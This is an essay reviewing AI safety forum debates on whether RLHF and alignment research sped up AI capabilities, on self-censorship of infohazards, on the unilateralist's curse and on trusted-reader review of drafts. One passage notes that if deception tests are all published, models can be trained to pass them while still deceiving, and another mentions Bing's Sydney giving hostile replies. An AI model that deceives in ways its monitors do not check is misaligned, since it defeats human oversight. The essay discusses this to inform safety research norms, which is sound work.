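Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought researchers had to build a basic solution before they could study how it fails, and that they would need the same techniques for more ambitious plans, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

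Christiano thought work on RLHF had only a small effect on capabilities. He argued that companies could have built nearly the same product by training models to imitate good conversations, and that they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, because the public would underestimate AI for longer and investment would grow more suddenly when people noticed their mistake.

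Neither of the two comparisons available to the participants settled the matter. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 without a reward model and a later version with one, and Christiano thought the later version was only modestly better. But the earlier version had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it also depended on human feedback. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two versions.

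Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which had become notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought the result was not commercially viable. Another participant blamed careless training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka said that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities laboratory to have set it up before ChatGPT. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka thought Schulman was a poor example because Schulman also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to do it. It is therefore hard to find a developer whose choices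 show what would have happened without safety researchers.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when they put numbers on the harm. Habryka guessed that the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion a year in AI, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful AI. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone. Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models had saved developers a few days.

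These are guesses by two well-informed people, one of whom was defending his own career. But they suggest that RLHF sped up AI by between days and a few months, far more than an ordinary forum post plausibly could.

The benefits are just as uncertain. A commenter argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and that otherwise it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. This is fair, but it means the work's main benefit was to give safety researchers an earlier start. He conceded that they had made less use of that start than he hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on small language models, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

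### Whether developers have used a forum post

Neither dispute produced a documented case of a developer using an idea from a forum post in a product. The early history of RLHF comes closest. Christiano says that he first posted on the topic in 2015. He took the idea to OpenAI himself when he joined two years later, and worked on it there with encouragement from his manager, Dario Amodei. Nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI needed the post.

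Early forum posts about scaling (making models more capable by making them larger and training them on more data) and prompting (wording requests to a model) are plausible candidates. A post that predates an industry practice may have influenced it, but laboratories also ran their own experiments. Establishing a case would require a citation, an internal message or a developer's testimony. The H3 case is well documented because academics cite their sources. An engineer who tries an idea from a LessWrong comment at work leaves no citation, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

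### Attempts to measure the effect

Researchers have recently more often voiced concern that safety work could advance capabilities than measured the effect. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank research priorities, one respondent feared that work on forecasting AI capabilities would also advance dangerous capabilities and cancel out its benefits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could advance the capabilities frontier or help one country's AI programme more than the other's. Neither work estimates the size of the effect.

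*Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on capabilities tests into a single score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. Results on about half of the safety tests largely tracked general capabilities. The link was strong for tests of truthfulness and much weaker for tests of bias. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy and weaponisation risk.

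A researcher can therefore improve many "safety" scores just by making a model more capable. This fits Chan's concession that some "alignment" research is really capabilities research. But the correlations do not show whether genuine safety research makes models more capable. Truthfulness scores, for example, would rise with capabilities even if no safety researcher had published anything.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment on ten alignment failures. Its authors tested whether fixing these failures damaged models' performance in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, and they acknowledge that a fix might harm abilities they did not test. Researchers who wanted to measure capabilities externalities could use the same design to look for gains, but they too could miss changes in untested abilities.

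Even a complete set of such tests would not measure how much sooner capabilities advanced than they would have without the safety work. Outsiders can rarely estimate this because they do not know the companies' plans.

### What a few cases cannot show

H3 came to public attention because the H3 paper credited interpretability, and RLHF did because ChatGPT became famous. These two cases are a poor sample of safety research, and even a random sample could miss rare harms. If a reviewer read 300 randomly chosen forum posts and found none that helped a developer, the true share could still be 1%, because at that rate about one sample in twenty would contain no such posts. On the Alignment Forum in 2021, 1% would have been about 20 posts.

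Chan made a related point about H3. He argued that few proposed improvements to AI last, so each case is weak evidence of how often safety work helps capabilities, but an improvement that does last could have a very large effect.

The public cases are also biased in both directions. Companies stay silent, and some people who know of examples will not name them, which makes the harm look smaller than it is. But researchers lose nothing by naming an inspiration in a paper, and people who want interpretability to seem useful will repeat the story, so the public cases may give safety research too much credit for what developers achieved.

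## How authors censor themselves

Authors who withhold an idea usually make that decision alone, often before writing a draft, so nobody else sees what is missing. Almost all the evidence about these decisions therefore comes from people describing their own habits or complaining about other people's.

### What authors leave out

The simplest form of self-censorship is not writing about a topic. An author can also state a conclusion but omit the mechanism behind it. For example, an author might predict that AI booking programs will soon plan three-week tours, but not name the technique that would let them do it.

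One LessWrong user complained that people kept quiet about capabilities ideas already in print because they did not want to draw attention to them. They would not mention a paper they considered a big advance, or share their opinion about the main ingredients of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Bostrom called the risk of drawing attention to ideas that are already known an attention hazard.

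Self-censorship can also stop research before there is anything to publish. The same user described researchers whose peers warned them against a project because it might produce dangerous results. A researcher who gives up the project, or avoids thinking about the subject, never learns whether the danger was real.

*Self-censoring on AI x-risk discussions?* (Decaeneus, 2024) gives a rare account of an author deciding how much to withhold. Decaeneus sometimes thought of new ways AI could cause a catastrophe, usually while answering people who considered one unlikely, and wondered how many of them to share now that AI systems can read the site. Decaeneus saw good reasons to share them. An AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would surely think of anything a forum user could. Holding back might also be like losing a chess game by defending against an imaginary threat, and dictators stay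 in power by making people afraid to talk to one another. Decaeneus was still uneasy, because an AI might be brilliant in some ways and short of ideas in others.

Someone replied that an idea with important possible benefits and no obvious large downside is worth sharing, and that most ideas are less new and less dangerous than their authors think. They added that anxious people tend to overestimate the harm and enthusiastic people the benefit. If so, which ideas the forums lose depends partly on which authors are anxious, as well as on which ideas are dangerous.

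### A forecast without its best evidence

Self-censorship can keep readers from seeing some of the reasons behind timelines, the forum term for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do any remote worker's job by 2030. Public trends alone would lead her to say 30%. The rest of her confidence comes from a little-known paper on giving models a lasting memory, and from a small experiment in which she got the method to work. She does not want to advertise the method, so her post describes the trends and says she has other reasons she would rather not discuss.

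If she gives both figures, readers can work out how much weight she puts on the hidden evidence. It raises the odds from 3:7 to 3:2, so she must think this evidence is 3.5 times as likely to exist if her forecast is right as if it is wrong. But readers cannot check whether the evidence deserves that weight. A reader who knows the field might have told her that two laboratories had tried the method and given up. Another might have noticed that the public trends already reflect the method, in which case she has counted it twice.

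Hidden evidence causes more trouble when several people rely on it. Suppose a second forecaster also starts from 30%, reports 60% and cites private reasons. If the two have independent evidence, a reader should multiply the odds by 3.5 twice, which gives a probability of 84%. If both are relying on the same paper, the probability is still 60%. The reader cannot tell which case applies, and the forecasters may not know either unless they compare notes.

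### The cost to group reasoning

The user who complained about silence over published papers compared LessWrong to a place where people think some true ideas are too risky to say aloud. No authority bans these ideas, but the residents censor themselves and rebuke anyone who speaks carelessly or seems likely to.

People there can still think for themselves, but they struggle to learn what others know. When a conversation gets close to a risky idea, the speaker has to talk around it or, more often, abandon the line of thought. The user argued that this causes mistakes even on subjects that seem safe, because facts about the world are connected. For example, someone who uses the forecast above to choose a career, or to decide which safety problem is most urgent, relies on a number that nobody outside could check.

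The user accepted some secrecy and would not have published a design for AGI, but complained that the community tolerated its own silence too easily while trying to solve a problem it could not fully discuss.

The user's main remedy relied on Yudkowsky's distinction between infohazards and exfohazards. Knowledge about capabilities is at most an exfohazard, so a researcher has no reason to avoid learning it. A person can write some code, run it and tell nobody, which the user thought harmless unless the program itself turned out to be the beginning of an AGI. Such work may be worth doing even if only the researcher and a few trusted friends learn from it.

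The option of keeping results private is a good reply to people who discourage research merely because the results might be dangerous. But a secret result can still influence which projects a researcher later takes up in public, and a researcher who writes the code with a commercial AI assistant has already sent it to a company that builds AI. A private experiment also gets little outside criticism, so the researcher may go on believing a mistaken result.

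The user also suggested showing some posts only to logged-in readers, and having closed research groups publish an email address where outsiders could send capabilities ideas. If the address attracted cranks, the groups could insist on a working demonstration. A demonstration sent privately helps a reviewer sort good ideas from bad without attracting developers.

### Ruthenis's rule for other people's ideas

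Authors also have to decide whether to post about ideas that other people consider dangerous. Suppose a researcher tells a colleague about an idea she thinks could speed up AI. He thinks it is obviously wrong and may want to refute it in a public post. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI-risk models*, argued against posting the refutation.

Alignment researchers have very different ideas about what makes AI dangerous. Ruthenis thought one of these views was probably close to the truth but unconvincing to nearly everyone who didn't hold it. If researchers feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, dangerous ideas will leak. The alternative is that people stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them, and each group becomes an echo chamber.

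Ruthenis made an exception to the rule for ideas that people already knew or later discovered for themselves. Otherwise, anyone told by a stranger that birds are an exfohazard could never mention birds again. Under this rule, telling someone a secret does not make them more likely to spread it, so people can confide in each other fairly safely. Ruthenis admitted that the protection was incomplete, because a secret might steer the listener's research towards the same idea, and the listener might then wrongly believe they would have found it anyway.

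A commenter restated the rule in terms of time, so that a listener who would have discovered the idea on his own a week later has to stay silent for only a week. This is sensible in principle, but the listener has to estimate the delay himself, and if he wants to publish, he has a reason to underestimate it.

Another commenter objected that the rule gave a veto to the most worried person. Suppose Alice describes her research to a colleague, and Bob, who isn't involved, thinks it is dangerous. If Bob's opinion counts, the colleague can't discuss Alice's work even if she doesn't mind, and some people think nearly everything about AI is dangerous. Leake read the rule more narrowly, as giving a say only to the person who shared the idea, and Ruthenis confirmed this reading.

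The objector accepted the narrower rule but thought it added little to ordinary confidentiality. One reply was that people treat an exfohazard differently from a personal secret. A friend's embarrassment is reason enough to keep her secret, whatever anyone else thinks of it. But the danger of an idea looks like a question of fact, so a listener who is sure the danger is imaginary may feel entitled to ignore a request for silence.

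Under the narrow reading, Bob has no veto, but someone worried about an idea can still restrict what others say by telling them about it. If she describes it to twenty colleagues, those who would not have found it themselves can no longer explain in public why it is wrong. Her colleagues can avoid this by agreeing on terms before they hear the idea.

### Beren's critique

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who writes under his first name, had worked at Conjecture, the company with the written infohazard policy. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) accepted that some ideas are dangerous, and said that anyone who found a way to train AI a hundred times faster should generally keep it secret. But he argued, from failures he had seen himself, that people in AI safety used the concept of infohazards too often.

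He had often heard people call their own ideas extremely infohazardous. When they told him the ideas, he recognised them from machine-learning papers that had been public for several years. Few people used these ideas because the evidence that they worked was mixed, so the people who reinvented them had not heard of them. Secrecy makes this mistake hard to correct, because the person who could point to the earlier paper never hears the idea.

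Beren also thought that strict secrecy wrongly assumed a single genius would solve alignment. In most fields, many people build on one another's work. Showing dangerous ideas only to a trusted group would overload its members with requests and cut off the outsiders likely to have most of the insights. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and Beren argued that he could not have made them if professors at a few elite universities had shared theoretical physics only among themselves.

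Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers, get clearer feedback from their experiments and, when Beren was writing, mostly shared their results. He concluded that alignment researchers could overtake them only by exchanging ideas more efficiently, and that strict norms made that exchange less efficient. The comparison is weaker now that leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, but researchers there still have far more colleagues to share ideas with.

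He proposed that nobody should call an idea infohazardous without strong evidence on four points:

- It improves capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- Machine-learning researchers don't already know it.
- It has no use for safety.

These conditions would prevent most false alarms, but the second is too strict because few independent researchers can afford to test an idea at scale. Someone with a promising but untested idea would never meet that condition and so would have no accepted reason to keep quiet.

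### The replies to Beren

Noosphere89 (2023) shared Beren's essay on LessWrong that December, in *The problem with infohazards as a concept*. A commenter objected that Beren had criticised the overuse of a valid concept, and Noosphere89 changed the title. The commenter was probably Byrnes, since he reused the comparison with rockets. He also thought that people could misjudge infohazards for years without noticing, because they rarely find out whether they were right.

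He also criticised Beren's conditions. He thought the danger depends on who is speaking and to whom, and that a component of a future technology can be important even if it does nothing for today's systems. His example was theoretical neuroscience, which he considered the most infohazardous AI work at the time, because a complete understanding of the brain would show people how to build powerful AI.

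He suggested asking instead whether capabilities researchers will work out and publish the idea before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If so, the author can wait for them and work on something else, which also avoids wasting effort if the idea turns out to be wrong. An author with several good projects loses little by waiting, but the loss is greater if the idea has important uses in safety or the author has nothing else to show an employer or funder.

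Other commenters defended the picture of science that Beren rejected. One argued that most scientific work applies a few compact ideas, and that a small group can discover such an idea even if developing it takes thousands of people. The main example was Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication at Bell Labs. According to this commenter, nobody else was close to his central results. By contrast, the inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, worried that another laboratory would invent it first. An opponent thought that engineers would soon have developed the practical uses of Shannon's theory without him, because digital computers had just made them worthwhile.

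The disagreement about Shannon matters to an author deciding whether to stay silent. Hiding a solution delays others only briefly if several groups are already working on the problem, but may delay them by years if nobody else has noticed it. However, an author often cannot tell a discovery of the second kind from a bad idea, since nobody else is working on either.

Another reply was that solving alignment is more like a single engineering project than like developing a whole field. Small teams write compilers and game engines without knowing everything about computer science, so a small private team might be able to solve alignment too. This assumes the team already knows roughly what it needs to build, and alignment researchers do not agree on that.

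Another commenter thought, like Leake, that what matters is how fast alignment advances relative to capabilities. This is a fair objection to arguments that consider only the benefits of openness. But Beren had claimed that secrecy hurts alignment research in particular, so the objection succeeds only if openness would help capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers.

Nobody in the discussion gave a well-documented example of the reinvented ideas that Beren described. When a reader asked for one, another said that people at Conjecture had apparently come up with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and had decided it was infohazardous shortly before other researchers published it. That reader was not an insider and described the story only as an understanding. If the story is true, the idea worked well, but keeping it secret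 achieved almost nothing.

### What researchers say they believe

The views in these discussions come from people who cared enough to comment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of a larger group, about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, and they recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong. The company gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each completed survey.

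Respondents rated two relevant statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

They generally disagreed with both. They also wrongly predicted that the alignment community as a whole would consider the two kinds of research incompatible.

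Berg and colleagues suggested that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work is unlikely to add much. This fits the arguments of Chan and Ryan, but the survey statements did not cover respondents' reasons. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, so most did care about the speed of AI progress.

The statements also concern whether to do research, not whether to publish it. A respondent could reject both and still keep most results private. The survey therefore cannot show how many researchers censor themselves. People who avoid LessWrong because they dislike public discussion were also less likely to take part. AE Studio had a stake in the result because it found the gap between actual and expected views interesting for its own research.

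The wrong predictions may be the most useful finding. Someone who thinks colleagues disapprove of research with capabilities externalities may keep quiet, even if most of them would not mind. Colleagues then see less open discussion and conclude that the norm is strict. The survey does not show that this happens, but it does show that the misunderstanding it depends on existed in 2024.

### Disapproval and reputation

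People on the forums usually express disapproval in comments. The LessWrong user who imagined the place with risky ideas said peers often rebuke people for saying something risky, or just for suggesting that they might. Gao thought people were already too scared to say things. A rebuke can influence many people, because everyone who reads it learns what to avoid.

Readers can also vote a post down, which makes it less prominent without telling the author why. But readers do not appear to punish people for criticising the norms. In LessWrong's list of posts on information hazards, Noosphere89's post about Beren's critique has 75 points and the post with Ruthenis's rule has 68. Readers might treat a post containing a capabilities idea more harshly than one arguing that people should be freer to share such ideas.

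An author may delete a paragraph for fear of disapproval or, separately, for fear of helping AI developers. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res) described people who express their worries about AI as if ashamed of them. He thought listeners respond very differently to someone who treats the same worries as obvious and sensible, and he urged people to say what they believe even if they work in AI policy. His advice concerns warnings about AI, which seldom contain anything useful to a developer.

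Habit also keeps people quiet. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, an EA Forum post, accepts that people sometimes need to promise secrecy but argues that many conversations are secret only through "social inertia". It suggests supporting people who suffer personally for speaking up, perhaps with prizes for early criticisms of effective altruism that were first ignored and later accepted.

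Concern for reputation can also affect whether an author calls an idea dangerous. A commenter on Beren's critique pointed out that doing so may look like boasting, since it implies that the author was clever enough to discover something important. The commenter suggested calling such ideas "trade secrets" when talking to people who would find the word "exfohazard" absurd. But in a community that respects secrecy, keeping an idea private can protect the author's reputation, because nobody can show that the idea is wrong.

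Some authors also worry that AI systems will learn from what they write. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses moving new accounts of how AI could cause harm off the public internet, but warns that this would make it harder for researchers outside the main organisations to work on those dangers.

An author who is unsure why they want to withhold an idea can imagine publishing it under a pseudonym. If that would remove most of the worry, the author is probably afraid for their reputation, since a developer can use an anonymous idea too. The test is imperfect because a pseudonym also reduces the danger a little, as developers pay more attention to famous authors. Someone who would still hesitate needs a better estimate of what the idea could do, and a colleague who knows the field may be able to give one.

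## Drafts and review by trusted readers

A colleague's advice can improve an author's estimate of a post's risks and benefits. It also guards against the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people with the same idea decides for everyone whether to publish it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

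In their model, everyone wants what is best for the world and nobody is biased towards publishing. Each person estimates the value of publishing, gets it wrong by some random amount, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The average estimate is usually close to the truth, but the highest one determines whether the idea comes out. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful publication for a good one, then:

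P(someone publishes) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose publication would do harm of size 1, and people's estimates are typically off by 1. A person deciding alone would publish 16% of the time. If four people each decide alone, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

A rational author can correct for this without talking to anyone. Her decision matters only if everyone else with the idea stays silent, so she should assume that she is the most optimistic and demand a higher estimated value before posting. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly bid below their own estimates, because whoever wins has probably overestimated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people overlook this correction and treat the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. But the size of the correction depends on how many others have the idea, which a forum author rarely knows.

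Instead of showing a draft to trusted readers, a writer could imagine a vote among everyone able to post the idea, and post only if she thinks most would approve. This suits an idea too dangerous to show anyone, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and asking real readers avoids that mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They also think that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have offset some of that deference. Their reply gives forum authors a reason to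 apply the advice with restraint. If Gao is right that people on the forums are already too scared to speak, more deference could make matters worse.

### What a few readers change

Suppose 20 people hold a harmful idea and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to post it. The chance that at least one of them posts it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Now suppose each person asks three readers and follows the majority. If the readers judge independently and each is wrong 5% of the time, at least two of the three will be wrong 0.7% of the time, and the chance that the idea is posted falls to about 14%.

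Readers also wrongly reject some good posts. The last column of the table assumes that authors and readers each reject a good post 20% of the time.

| Who decides | Harmful idea held by 20 people appears | One author's good post stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Each author alone | 64% | 20% |
| Majority of three readers | 14% | 10% |
| Three readers who must all agree | 0.25% | 49% |

A majority vote reduces both the number of harmful posts published and the number of good posts blocked. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates harmful posts, but it blocks nearly half of the good ones because any reader can veto them. Bostrom and colleagues regard a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic person decides for everybody. Their example is the veto held by each permanent member of the UN Security Council.

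A veto mainly holds back original ideas. If 20 people have the same good idea, one of them will almost certainly get it past the readers, but if only one person has it, a veto may keep it from everyone for years. For an idea that only one person has, requiring unanimous approval instead of a majority stops 0.7 more of every 100 harmful posts but blocks 38 more of every 100 good ones. If good and harmful drafts are equally common, the change is worthwhile only if a harmful post does more than fifty times as much harm as a good post does good.

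These figures also assume that the readers make their mistakes independently. If they trained together, or read the same essays about AI risk, they may all make the same mistake. If they think alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance that the harmful idea appears rises from 14% to 44%. If they always think alike, it is 64%, the same as with no review. A majority vote also doesn't help if the readers have no skill, because three people who are each wrong half the time will produce a majority that is wrong half the time.

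All 20 authors could also consult the same three readers. If those readers gave every author the same answer, the harmful idea would appear only 0.7% of the time. But if they wrongly rejected a good idea, none of the authors would post it.

### From private draft to release

Suppose the researcher with a fix for the AI booking program wants advice before posting. She writes a private draft and a summary that describes what the fix achieves but not how it works. She needs the summary because showing someone the draft is already a disclosure. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission could cause a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, and according to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. An author can therefore show the summary to one reader first, and reveal the mechanism only if that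 reader cannot judge the risk without it.

Next, the author should choose readers from more than one group, including one who knows what AI developers already do and another who can judge how much the fix would help safety. She should settle on the readers and how to count their answers before anybody replies. If she keeps asking until someone says yes, she brings back the unilateralist's curse. If five readers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful post, there is a 23% chance that at least one will approve it.

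A reviewer who is asked only "Is this all right to post?" may say yes out of politeness. Michael Aird's *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do* (LessWrong, 2020) suggests a quick test of whether a piece of information deserves careful thought, based on its "potency", roughly how much it could affect, and its "counterfactual rarity", roughly how few people would otherwise have it. The researcher can ask the reviewer which paragraph would help a developer most, how soon a developer would have had the idea anyway, and whether the post would still be useful to safety researchers without that paragraph.

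If two of the three readers object to the fix but not to the finding behind it, she can explain that the program overspends because it loses track of early instructions, and leave out the fix. The readers should check the new version too, since an expert may be able to work out the fix from what remains. She can then release the post to a larger group, or to everyone.

Authors often share drafts in Google Docs, where colleagues can comment in the margin while the author revises. But each reader sees the earlier comments, so a confident first objection may sway the rest, and the benefit of asking several people depends on independent answers. The author can avoid this by asking each reader for a private verdict before opening the document to comments. LessWrong's editor also lets authors share unpublished drafts with chosen people, but neither tool can stop a reader from passing the idea on.

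### Kosoy's call for a policy

Vanessa Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to make such decisions alone, because they require knowledge of AI and of how scientific progress happens. In September 2020 she called for a public debate among alignment researchers to produce a shared policy, or at least a range of reasonable ones. AI safety organisations might already have had their own rules, but as far as she knew, they did not share or coordinate them. She thought this could lead to bad results even if each organisation acted sensibly.

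She wanted the policy to explain which results researchers should publish, whom they could ask for advice, and what they should do with a dangerous result. For example, they might show it to a small circle or run experiments in secret. She also wanted several levels of precaution for testing new algorithms, with stricter levels for more promising ones. These precautions could include limits on computing power.

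Kosoy listed some considerations without claiming to have the answers. In her view, researchers should usually avoid starting work they could not publish, although its dangers sometimes become clear only later. She expected most results to be public while safe AI remained a collective effort, and thought the case for secrecy would grow once a single group might be able to finish building it.

One commenter doubted that anybody could write good rules in advance, because important discoveries are by definition unexpected. They preferred to judge each result on its details, but accepted one fixed rule that researchers should talk to a few senior people before publishing. This would reduce the unilateralist's curse but not eliminate it. The least cautious organisation would decide instead of the least cautious person, and there are fewer organisations than people.

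The same commenter described an American magazine's plan to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A draft reached a professor who opposed the project, and then the US Department of Energy, which went to court to stop publication. Outsiders took the lawsuit as a sign that the article was at least partly right. A trusted reader's objection can reveal as much if it becomes public, so the review should usually stay private.

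The commenter also suggested publishing borderline work quietly, perhaps under a pseudonym. Someone else warned that software might later identify authors by their writing style and draw attention to those papers. A reply, apparently from Kosoy, defended rules made in advance. Researchers could list what is still missing from powerful AI and rate each result by how much of a gap it fills, how practical it is and how surprising it is. But the list might itself be an infohazard, and if they kept it secret, nobody else could debate the policy. Researchers could partly solve this by publishing the rating scale and keeping only the list private.

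Another objection was that machine-learning researchers outside the alignment community should help write any rules about what to withhold, since the rules would affect them. Kosoy answered that she wanted rules for her own research and for people who shared her concerns. Outside researchers were the people she wanted to withhold results from. She was right that a secrecy rule cannot depend on the consent of those it excludes, but a group that never consults them will find it hard to tell which ideas they already have.

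Some of the discussion was about the word "policy". A commenter who supported Kosoy pointed out that moderators could enforce rules on their own site, but authors who disagreed would publish elsewhere. The commenter preferred to offer guidance and resources. Kosoy agreed that her policy would be voluntary, but thought that people who pledged to follow it would earn more trust and so gain access to unpublished work. Someone then proposed a web page with advice and a list of trusted people willing to read drafts in confidence. The page would have helped authors without contacts the most. Almost two years later, Conjecture still found that very few forum posts had tried to turn the debate into a policy that anyone could follow.

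### Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme for interpretability

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a more specific procedure, which they called differential publishing, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by tracing the computations inside it. Under their scheme, work that might greatly help capabilities goes first to a few trusted people and organisations, while work with little such potential goes straight to the public.

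One account describes four stages of sharing research, each with a larger audience. The author first sends a Google Doc or private preprint to a few people who would benefit from it and can keep it confidential. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum come next, because they probably have a higher share of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue. The third stage is a preprint server, which reaches academics, who seldom count blog posts as research. The last is a conference paper, which reaches the most varied audience and does the most for an author's reputation. A forum post can suddenly reach a wider audience than its stage suggests, as happened to work by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

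Hobbhahn and Chan advised authors to consider what each larger audience adds. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. The other benefits are vaguer, such as attracting people to the field, or personal, such as citations. Publication also encourages authors to explain their work well and lets others find mistakes, so an author who stops at the first stage gives up these benefits as well as publicity.

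They thought interpretability research could help developers by including an improvement, inspiring one, as happened with H3, or letting engineers test changes faster. A fundamental insight carries the most risk because it could change how developers design or train models. Probing, which checks whether a model's internal signals contain particular information, seemed safer to them. Another example of a known finding carries very little risk. A few publications probably account for most of the good and harm, so publishing five minor results safely does not show that a major one will be safe.

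If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, and the models could still deceive people in ways nobody had thought to check. Researchers should therefore keep a few tests private. Sharing them only with trusted readers is useful even if the tests contain nothing that would make AI more powerful.

The scheme lets authors decide for themselves whether their work is risky enough for the first stage. Hobbhahn and Chan tell them to consult someone senior if they are unsure, but an author who is wrongly sure that a dangerous idea is harmless, the case the unilateralist's curse describes, will not ask. One way to close this gap would be for every author to show a short summary to one other person, even when the answer seems obvious.

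Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from other researchers. Stephen Casper thought it was often better to avoid work too risky to publish, and that the people who did such work should not stand to profit from it. Nanda cared more about which projects researchers choose than about how they publish. He considered indirect effects on capabilities too hard to predict, and thought worrying about them would paralyse people. But he recommended asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without teaching anyone more about how models work. A trusted reader can answer this more easily than a question about the distant future.

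### The case against special caution

Several commenters on the post thought interpretability needed no special caution. One made Ryan's argument that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities. The commenter also compared AI with nuclear physics. A physicist who suspects a particular result would help build a bomb may have good reason to keep it quiet, but withholding physics in general because it might somehow help would achieve almost nothing. Like Chan, the commenter thought research not aimed at capabilities was unlikely to advance them much.

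Another participant replied that the aim of research is a poor guide to its effects. Many machine-learning courses use the explanations of neural networks by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, which suggests that they help people build AI. The first commenter thought teachers chose them because they were interesting and well presented. The two discussed betting on whether good engineers would name any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten most useful things to read. A survey of engineers would not show how much his work speeds up AI development, but it would be better evidence than either had. Potts credits close study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, which supports the second participant. But he notes that much of this study was informal, so developers may have learned much without the kind of interpretability research that appears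 on the forums.

One commenter thought that understanding a model helps people align it and improve it about equally. Some insights may help one more than the other, but people would often find out which only years after publication. If so, trusted readers can't reliably predict whether a draft will help alignment or capabilities more, and adding more readers does not solve the problem. They may still do better on an easier question, such as whether a draft contains a trick that an engineer could use next week.

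Others thought that secrecy would hold interpretability back more than it would a theoretical subject. The LessWrong user 1a3orn compared interpretability tools to early cars, which improved through thousands of small changes. Ordinary users have to find the faults in such tools, and a small circle cannot replace them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily. An academic in the discussion added that colleagues in machine learning would publish something anyway, and that it would be better for them to publish interpretability research than capabilities research.

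James Payor disagreed. He admired Anthropic's work on the internals of Transformers but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because improving AI seems easier than understanding it and attracts far more people. He suggested recruiting researchers through invitation-only workshops instead. When someone asked how private sharing would work outside a single organisation and who had tried it, he said he mostly meant keeping work within one research group and had no better answer for independent researchers.

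The commenters make a good case for publishing routine work, which Hobbhahn and Chan would release immediately anyway. The commenters' arguments are weaker for a rare fundamental insight, because the average effect of interpretability research is a poor guide to the effect of such an insight.

### Who counts as trusted

A good reader can keep a secret, knows what developers have already tried, and has nothing to gain from whether the draft is published. Few people meet all three conditions. Employees of leading laboratories know the most about current methods, but they have a stake in their company's success and may not be free to say that it already has the idea in the draft. An independent researcher can be more impartial but may mistake an old idea for a new one. Authors can partly make up for these limits by choosing several readers with different weaknesses.

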